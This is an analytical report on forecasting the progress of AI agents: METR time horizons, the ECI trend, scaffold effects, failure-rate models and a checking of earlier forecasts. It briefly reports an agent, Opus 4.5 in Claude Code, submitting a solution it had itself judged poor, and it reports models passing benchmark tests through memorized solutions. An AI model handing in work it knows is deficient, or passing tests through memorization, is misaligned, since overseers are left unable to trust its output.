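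There is little evidence about how fast agents are improving at work that a computer can't mark. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Only repeating the test with later models would show how fast they are closing the gap. Until someone does that, a forecaster has better grounds for applying the faster slope to coding agents than to agents that do general office work.

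### How much of the past to fit

Fitting one straight line to everything since 2023 averages two different rates, which gives a rate too low for the present. Starting the line in September 2024 avoids this, and the arrival of reasoning models that month is a reason to choose it apart from how the graph looks. The data alone locate the break much less precisely. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two lines that had to meet, and the best fit put the break in April 2024, with a 90 percent range from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

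Starting later still has a cost. The standard error of a slope is

*s* / √(sum of (*t* − *t̄*)²),

where *s* is the typical scatter of the points around the line, *t* is each model's release date and *t̄* is the average date. A shorter window has fewer points, and they lie closer to the average date, so the sum shrinks quickly. ECI records since o1-mini scatter by about 1.2 points and arrive every 53 days on average. If they were evenly spaced, the errors would be:

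| Window | Records | Standard error of slope, points a year | Effect on a two-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 13 | 0.6 | 1 month |
| 10 months | 7 | 1.6 | 3 months |
| 5 months | 4 | 3.7 | 6 months |

When the window is extremely short, the estimated pace can depend heavily on where the window starts, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, and when it tested the model in April 2026, it compared the slopes before and after a chosen breakpoint. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that a break at Opus 4.5 gave a later slope of 28.8 points a year, while a break at Opus 4.6, just two months before Mythos Preview, gave 67.4. The article also considered a scenario it called unlikely, in which time horizons would now double every month.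 They would then pass 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026, up from about a workweek in METR's November figure.

Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's index. At 67.4 points a year, the best score would have reached 181 by 24 July, and at 28.8 it would have reached 169 or 170. Anthropic released Opus 5 that day. It scored 162.1, the highest Anthropic had measured, with a 95 percent range from 158.0 to 167.3. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had both fallen back to the old trend. Opus 5 was above it, so the old trend was too low by then, but both new slopes were much too high. A slope measured over a window that ends on an exceptional model is likely to be too high, because a model whose score makes a forecaster suspect a new trend is more likely than most to have scored well partly by luck.

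The scores in any window have to come from the same version of the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the ECI's statistical method on 4 November 2026, after Epoch AI had estimated the slopes of 14 and 6. Anyone combining those slopes with newer scores should refit the trend first.

Fitting only the recent part also discards the evidence that trends break. The line through the non-reasoning records, if extended, reaches only 144 by June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 162, and doesn't reach 162 until spring 2029. The ECI record since GPT-4 contains one such break in about three and a half years. If breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of another within two years is a little over 40 percent. One break is too few to establish the rate with any confidence, though, and the next could be a slowdown. A forecaster can use the slope since September 2024 for the central estimate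 and the longer record to widen the range. Epoch AI's 90 percent range doesn't include the risk of a break, because it is calculated on the assumption that the current line continues.

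## In what ways do agents follow the models they are built on, and in what ways not?

A trend in model releases helps forecast agents only if agents improve when models do. They usually do, but agents can also improve without a new model, and a small improvement in a model can improve an agent a lot.

### Why a better model usually makes a better agent

An agent's decisions come from its model, and a developer can often put a new model into an existing scaffold, so the agent improves as soon as the model comes out. The same companies also build both models and agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI makes the GPT models and the coding agent Codex, so more computing power or a better training method tends to help both.

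In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, describes a project to train a program to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, before capable language models existed. A program that presses keys at random almost never achieves anything, so it got too few rewards to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model had to come first.

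Statistical evidence also supports treating ability as general. Pimpale and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. They relied on this finding when they used chatbot ratings to predict agents' scores. But all six benchmarks they used to check their methods tested models without tools, so they still had to assume that the methods would work for agents.

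Answering hard questions and working through long tasks are different skills. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview by Filan, METR researcher David Rein pointed out that models could solve mathematics olympiad problems that very few people can, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He suggested that task length may capture something like the number of actions a task requires, separately from the expertise each action takes. A new model could therefore set a record on science questions and still be only slightly better as an agent than its predecessor.

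### How much the scaffold matters

Agents can improve without a new model. The clearest evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 33 to 62.2 percent with a better scaffold. The best scaffolds for this benchmark typically used more computation and incorporated knowledge of the test, with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

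METR's formula gives only a rough estimate of this gain, because SWE-bench Verified is a different test from METR's. The odds of success rose by a factor of 3.3, from about 0.5 to about 1.6. On a curve with the typical slope of 0.86, that increase corresponds to a time horizon about four times as long. This is two doublings, or 14 months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. In February, METR (2026) tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back compared with commercial coding agents:

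| Scaffold | How it works |
|---|---|
| ReAct | The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats |
| Triframe | One copy of the model advises, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct's, with a better file editor and more elaborate instructions |
| Claude Code | A simple loop that can start extra copies of the model to search files or plan |

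METR compared the time horizons of Claude Code and ReAct, both running Opus 4.5, and of Codex and Triframe, both running GPT-5. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, though Codex was probably no better than Triframe and may have been worse.

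The commercial agents may do better in ordinary use, where someone regularly checks their work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also thought better instructions could moderately improve both agents.

One explanation for the smaller effect is that developers now train models to plan, test and retry, which earlier scaffolds had to make them do. ReAct's strong results fit this explanation, because ReAct adds so little to the model. But the two comparisons are not equivalent, because Pimpale and colleagues compared a basic scaffold with one tuned to a single benchmark, while METR compared general scaffolds on a wide mix of tasks. METR's preliminary tests also suggest that the choice of scaffold still matters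 somewhat, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

In the public SWE-bench Verified results that Pimpale and colleagues used, almost every score came from a different scaffold. A trend fitted to those scores therefore combines gains from better models with gains from better scaffolds, and it will overestimate future scores if most of the scaffold gains have already been made.

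### Training, computation and teams

Developers can also train a model specifically for agent work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Release dates capture these gains because they reach users in new models, but their size depends on what the developer chose to train the model to do. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, for example, is a version of GPT-5 for coding agents. METR did not test it in the February comparison but doubted that it would more than double GPT-5's horizon, though even a doubling would equal several months of average progress.

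More computation per task can help as well. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of fixing a bug and a test can identify a successful fix, five independent attempts succeed

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97 percent of the time.

The real gain from repeated attempts is likely to be much smaller, because the agent fails some tasks however often it tries. Near GPT-5's time horizon, METR's tasks split about evenly into ones it always passed, ones it always failed and ones with mixed results. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the agent completes 50 percent of all the tasks with one attempt and 66 percent with five. Letting an agent work longer on a single attempt also has limits. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed.

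Teams of agents can complete more work without any increase in the time horizon. METR does not count work that splits easily as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand agents could work on them all at once, and the horizon would stay at an hour. Fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem does not split easily, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. A forecast of how much software a company can produce therefore has to include the number of agents as well as their time horizon.

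### How small errors compound

Agents also differ from models in how errors add up. A chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a hundred is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that makes one fatal mistake in every hundred steps is far less reliable on a long task, because it has to get every step right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ:

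| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A modest improvement in a model can become a large improvement in an agent. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 99 to 99.5 percent, its score on a test of single steps rises by half a point, and most chatbot users would not notice. But the error rate halves, which roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. This also suggests why steady progress could produce exponential growth in time horizons, which double each time the error rate halves.

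The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, but agents can catch some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 2 percent of steps and notices and repairs half of those errors. Then 1 percent of steps ruin the task, and the agent completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time. If it learns to repair three quarters of its errors, that rises to 61 percent, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to greater reliability and self-awareness, as well as to better reasoning and tool use. A test that scores only a model's first answer would miss an improvement in catching errors.

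### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this reasoning into a formula that can be checked against METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

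where *t* is the task's length in human time and *h*, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that has a 50 percent chance of doing Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also predicts how an agent's success on a single task changes over time. Suppose the failure rate halves every seven months and an agent now completes the task 1 percent of the time. Each halving takes the square root of the success rate, so it rises to 10 percent after 7 months, 32 percent after 14, 56 percent after 21 and 75 percent after 28. Someone who tried the agent only at the start and two years later might think there had been a breakthrough, although the failure rate had fallen steadily.

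Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322. METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been

0.322 × 137 = 44 minutes.

METR's figure for the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, but this alone does not refute the formula. The formula's figure of 44 minutes is well inside the 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes given in a LessWrong discussion started by tdko.

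Other models' ratios of 80% horizon to 50% horizon also fall below a third, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and Kwa and colleagues found a typical ratio of about a fifth. If the true ratio were a third, random error should have put some models above it. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratios partly reflect the shape of that curve. A better test would fit competing curves to the individual task results.

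### Failure rates that fall with length

Hamilton (2026) carried out such a test with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to study failures and deaths. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*).

When *κ* is 1, this is Ord's formula. When *κ* is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 for every model tested, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. A *κ* of 0.67 would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the same as METR's figure.

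The results persuaded Ord to abandon the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepts that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the original formula implied. It isn't yet clear from the data which replacement is best. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 models, and each curve fit seven of them better.

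The choice matters for milestones far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the three curves give:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of completing a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 13 hours | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve, with a slope of 0.86 | 11 minutes | 8 hours | 23% |
| Weibull curve, with *κ* = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 20% |

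All three curves describe an agent that completes half of its week-long tasks. Under Ord's original formula, that agent would almost never complete a month-long task, while under the other two it would complete about one in five. The curves also give very different 99 percent horizons, the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. The size of the difference depends heavily on the fitted values. In Ord's own comparison, the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's.

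The failure rate can fall because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, a possibility that Ord raised in the 2025 paper, so a falling rate does not have to mean that agents recover from mistakes or settle into a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of work, with a half-life of eight hours on familiar tasks and one hour on unfamiliar ones, and that a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The agent completes 25 percent of the eight-hour tasks. It completes 12.5 percent of the 16-hour tasks, rather than the 6 percent that a constant overall failure rate would imply, because nearly all its successes at these lengths are on familiar tasks, where its success rate halves with every eight hours of task length.

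GPT-5's results suggest that such mixing is important. If its chance of success depended only on task length, it would have a 40 to 63 percent chance on each attempt at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Six attempts at the same task would then all have the same result on only 3 to 7 percent of tasks. METR found that they did on about two thirds. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, not from occasional slips. Fewer slips would not help with those tasks, so compounding explains only part of why a better model makes a better agent.

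Hamilton also found that better models had lower failure rates overall but no consistent change in *κ*. If that continues, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons should all have about the same doubling time. In early 2026, however, the 50% horizon appeared to grow faster than the 80% horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion of the figures, considers whether measurement noise inflated the recent 50% estimates. Until more long tasks are available, a forecast for 99% reliability needs a much wider range than one for 50%.

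### Self-driving cars as a rival reference class

Some people think self-driving cars are a better guide to agents than past language models are. Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, argued this in his October 2025 interview with Patel. He was responding to claims that 2025 would be the year of agents, and said this would instead be the "decade of agents".

Karpathy bases his argument on the gap between a demonstration and a product. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in a car from the project that became Waymo, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, he still did not consider it finished. He explained the delay as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so going from 90 percent to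 99 percent takes about as much as going from 99 to 99.9. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

Ord's original formula also implies that each nine takes about the same time to reach, if time horizons double at a steady rate. Each additional nine makes the horizon about ten times shorter, which takes 3.3 doublings to recover. At seven months per doubling, that is 23 months per nine, within the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's recollection implies for Tesla. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports for late 2026, it would be 12 months. Karpathy's picture is therefore compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. The disagreement is about how quickly each nine arrives and how many a useful agent needs.

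Patel raised several objections to the comparison:

- Developers of self-driving cars spent years teaching them to recognise objects and handle unfamiliar situations, whereas language models already have much of this general understanding. Moving an agent to a new kind of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city.
- A car has to react at once, which limits the size of its model. An agent doing office work can usually take longer.
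- Every additional robotaxi requires a new car, while running another copy of an agent is cheap.

Karpathy largely accepted the last two points, and said that software is a million times easier to change than anything physical. He was less convinced by the first, because language models still make many mistakes and he did not think they generalise as well as the objection assumes. He also expected law, insurance and public attitudes to slow the adoption of agents, as they had with self-driving cars.

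Another common objection is that mistakes do less harm in software. In Patel's summary, self-driving took so long because failures do so much harm, and human drivers make a mistake only about once every seven years. But Karpathy had already argued that important software is similar, because a mistake in it can expose the private data of millions of people. Patel added that an agent that writes code constantly would do seven years' worth of work in much less time. Still, companies can use coding agents at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a driverless car, because they can test and review code before using it, while a car's mistakes take effect immediately.

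The dispute is partly about what "agent" means. Willison (2025), a software developer, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he noticed that Karpathy meant something closer to an employee or intern that a company could hire. By the looser definition in this report, agents had clearly arrived by then. Karpathy used Claude Code and Codex every day and called them extremely impressive, but said they lacked the intelligence, computer skills and ability to keep learning that an employee needs.

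Self-driving has advanced since the interview, in which Karpathy said that Waymo had very few cars. Waymo had at least 3,600 cars in its ten largest markets, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). By September, its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, but its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), which lends some support to Karpathy's doubts about the economics.

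Agents have improved much faster over the same period. GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model when Karpathy spoke, had a time horizon of a few hours, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a workweek. That weakens the case for a full decade but does not rule it out, because the horizon measures the length of tasks that an agent completes half the time, and an employee has to be more reliable than that. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work in November, even the best fell short of what it expects of its staff.

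Self-driving is also only one case, and its lesson depends on the starting point chosen. Public service in 14 cities came about 12 years after Karpathy's perfect drive and 40 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck. Karpathy described his ten-year estimate as an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and did not derive it from either figure.

The comparison is most useful for milestones that require high reliability. The slow progress from 90% reliability upward matters a great deal for forecasting when agents will complete month-long tasks 99% of the time, but little for forecasting when they will complete them half the time. Under Ord's original formula, the 99% horizon reaches a given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does, and under the Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.6 it takes 10.2. At doubling times between 3.6 and 7 months, agents would reach 99% reliability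 on tasks of a given length roughly two to six years after they reach 50%.

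## How have forecasts of this kind turned out?

Some forecasts have passed their target dates and can now be checked against results. The most carefully specified forecasts came from Pimpale and colleagues, who set out their method, data and target date in February 2025.

### Predicting benchmark scores from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from either its release date or its training compute. Two of the methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict the model's general ability, then convert that into a benchmark score.

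They tried two measures of general ability. PC-1, short for "first principal component", is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of comparisons between the two.

The first step is a straight line from release date (or compute) to general ability. They fitted it only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. The second step is a sigmoid from general ability to score, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 100 percent. They fitted it to all the models because they expected ability to translate into scores in the same way for weak and strong models.

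Two of their models are enough to show how this works. In their simple scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 17.1 percent of the SWE-bench Verified bugs and o1 resolved 34.2 percent. They dated the models 407 days apart, and o1's Elo rating was 79 points higher, at 1335. At that rate, the best rating would rise another 74 points by 1 January 2026. On a sigmoid, equal steps in rating multiply the odds of success by equal factors. The 79 points raised the odds from 0.21 to 0.52, a factor of 2.5, so another 74 points should raise them by a factor of 2.37:

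0.52 × 2.37 = 1.23, and 1.23 / (1 + 1.23) = 55 percent.

The full calculation, using all the data, gave 54 percent. With only two models, the rating cancels out, and a sigmoid fitted directly to the dates gives the same answer. The rating helps when there are more models, because forecasters can use the weaker ones to learn how ability translates into scores.

### How well the methods did on past data

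To choose between the methods, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models were:

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
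|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. An error of 0.082 means predictions were typically off by about 8 percentage points.

Release date predicts scores well only for frontier models, because developers also keep releasing small, weak ones. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, release date alone had the largest error of the four measures they tried, at 0.146, compared with 0.080 for Elo.

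The ranking of the six methods is based on very few cases. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, for example, only about four models set a record after the first quarter of the data, so each method's error there comes from about four predictions. Some of the test periods were only two months long. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer forecasts, although their own ran for almost a year.

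The agent forecasts used the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because most frontier models had public Elo ratings. Many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1, and their developers no longer disclosed training compute.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. The lower one assumed their own simple scaffold, and the higher one assumed the best scaffolds on public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no public results from such scaffolds, so it has only a lower forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025:

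| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Best result | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 3 months behind |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 55% | 66% | 82% | 6 months ahead |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | | 1.13 | 17 months ahead |

RE-Bench scores run from 0 for the starting code to 1 for the human experts' result, and can go higher. The comparison uses the best-scaffold forecast where there is one. The last column roughly converts points to time. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for when the best agents would reach 90 percent on Cybench was December 2026. A sigmoid from 66 percent in January to 90 percent in December passes 82 percent in early July, about six months after agents actually reached it.

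The RE-Bench error is the largest but also the least certain. The score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and the forecast used earlier results from METR, which had not tried hard to get the best performance from the models. Still, the forecast's best guess was that agents would match the human experts in December 2026, and they did so about a year earlier. That is within the 95 percent confidence interval, but the interval was very wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033.

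Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Their data included only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, and they expected that models trained to reason at length could improve faster than the trend. Results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that expectation. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps partly because gains from better scaffolds had slowed.

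### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful target

The benchmark itself also turned out to be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail.

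That makes about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved all the other problems but none of these would score 83.6 percent, below the 87 percent that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. They assumed an upper limit of 100 percent for their sigmoid.

Epoch AI was less sure that faulty problems explained the shortfall. It estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems had errors, and noted that 87 percent had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested. OpenAI's second finding, that the models had been trained on some of the solutions, may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the official fix for one problem from its identification number alone. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that would reject any other correct solution.

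A higher score could therefore reflect better programming ability or more memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark as flawed. Anyone who had forecast when models would reach 90 percent on it would learn little about agents from whether the forecast was right.

### Greenblatt's forecasts before and after GPT-5

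Forecasts of METR's time horizon avoid this ceiling. Shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted that its time horizon would be 2.75 hours. He started from o3, which had come out four months earlier with a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Horizons had recently been doubling every four months, so the trend implied 3 hours. He lowered this slightly because of early reports about GPT-5 and a disappointing result from another recent model, Claude Opus 4.

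METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The forecast was too high by about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress at the rate he had assumed. That error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, which had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 4.5 hours. According to a comment in the discussion started by tdko, GPT-5 could have reached 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, which would have made the forecast almost exact.

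Greenblatt's next forecast did worse. He had thought that progress in 2025 might be fast enough to bring horizons of 8 hours by the time GPT-5 was released. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes how he lowered his expectations after the release. He estimated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, but he now expected them to double about every 170 days for the next two years. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent.

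At 170 days per doubling, the longest time horizon would have been 11 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, or 17 hours if we start from METR's revised figure for GPT-5. METR measured about 40 hours. Agents reached a workweek-long horizon seven to ten months earlier than this forecast implied.

In 2026, Greenblatt revised his views again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that Opus 4.5 and the coding model Codex 5.2 were significantly better than he had expected, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. It puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Some readers had been even more pessimistic after GPT-5, including a commenter in tdko's discussion who expected growth to fall below the older, slower trend before horizons reached 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months after GPT-5's release, well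 above that trend.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate because the trend might have sped up.

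Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The forecast rise from 5 hours to 24 required the horizon to double every 178 days. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it grew by 1.3 doublings in 73 days. In early March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Part of that jump could have been measurement error. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives METR's first confidence interval for the model, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted the top of that range, and its January revision lowered the upper limit to 2.3 times the estimate, or about 12 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was therefore at the edge of the plausible range for Opus 4.5. But Cotra also relied on results from individual tasks. Of the 19 software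 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time.

By November, METR's figure for the best models was about a workweek. That figure comes from a test set with much longer tasks than the original 170 METR was using when Cotra made the forecast. Taken at face value, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours put the result at Cotra's 80th percentile almost four months before the end of the year.

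Cotra's original median of 24 hours was probably too low even allowing for the change in tasks. METR's previous revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. If the new tasks raised GPT-6 Astra's by as much, its horizon on the old scale would be about 26 hours. A larger error could put it below the median, though. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put GPT-6 Astra anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Keeping the old tasks would not have removed the uncertainty, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours on them unreliable, and Cotra's median was already higher than that.

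Cotra's second forecast may turn out slightly too high. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in early September would become about 85 hours by the end of December. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish that from 100 hours.

### *AI 2027* and the record of its first year

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. It included many predictions that people could check within months, such as that agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025.

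AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best score at that point as 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1. The best score was 72 percent when the group made the forecast, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) calls the forecast remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 percent at the end of September, and it gives Opus 4.1 a score of 80 percent in August. These higher scores probably come from letting the model make several attempts and choose one. If so, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether such scores count, which the group did not specify.

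The group graded its other predictions by comparing each quantity's actual growth rate with its growth rate in the scenario. Overall, it estimated that real progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Weighting the predictions equally would give an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate the result. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025.

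The group's forecast of time horizons has two grades because the published graph contained an error. Horizons at 80 percent reliability grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the underlying model. The lower figure is the fairer grade for what the group published, since readers in 2025 could see only the graph, but the higher figure is a better measure of whether its reasoning was sound.

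### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The group has since revised its forecasts several times. Most of the revisions concern the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The dates below are medians, so each forecaster gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone by then:

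| Forecast published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The scenario had put a similar milestone in March 2027. Lifland said in tdko's discussion that his own median was later than the scenario's when it came out, so March 2027 is not a fair starting point for measuring how far his forecast moved. Both forecasters' dates moved later during 2025, when progress fell short of the scenario on most of the quantities they tracked.

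*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved the dates forward for several reasons. METR's revised task set showed faster growth than the original, and new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone would bring the milestone more than six months closer, and even a perfectly accurate trend line would not have predicted it, because it came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires.

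The August revision made the forecast less dependent on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other measures: the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20 for the Automated Coder:

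log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months.

That gives May 2028. The full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives an earlier date. The simple formula's result depends heavily on the current uplift, and estimates of the uplift conflict. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The formula gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

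The group was somewhat encouraged that the time horizon, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. But the forecasters disagreed widely about the risk of delay. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

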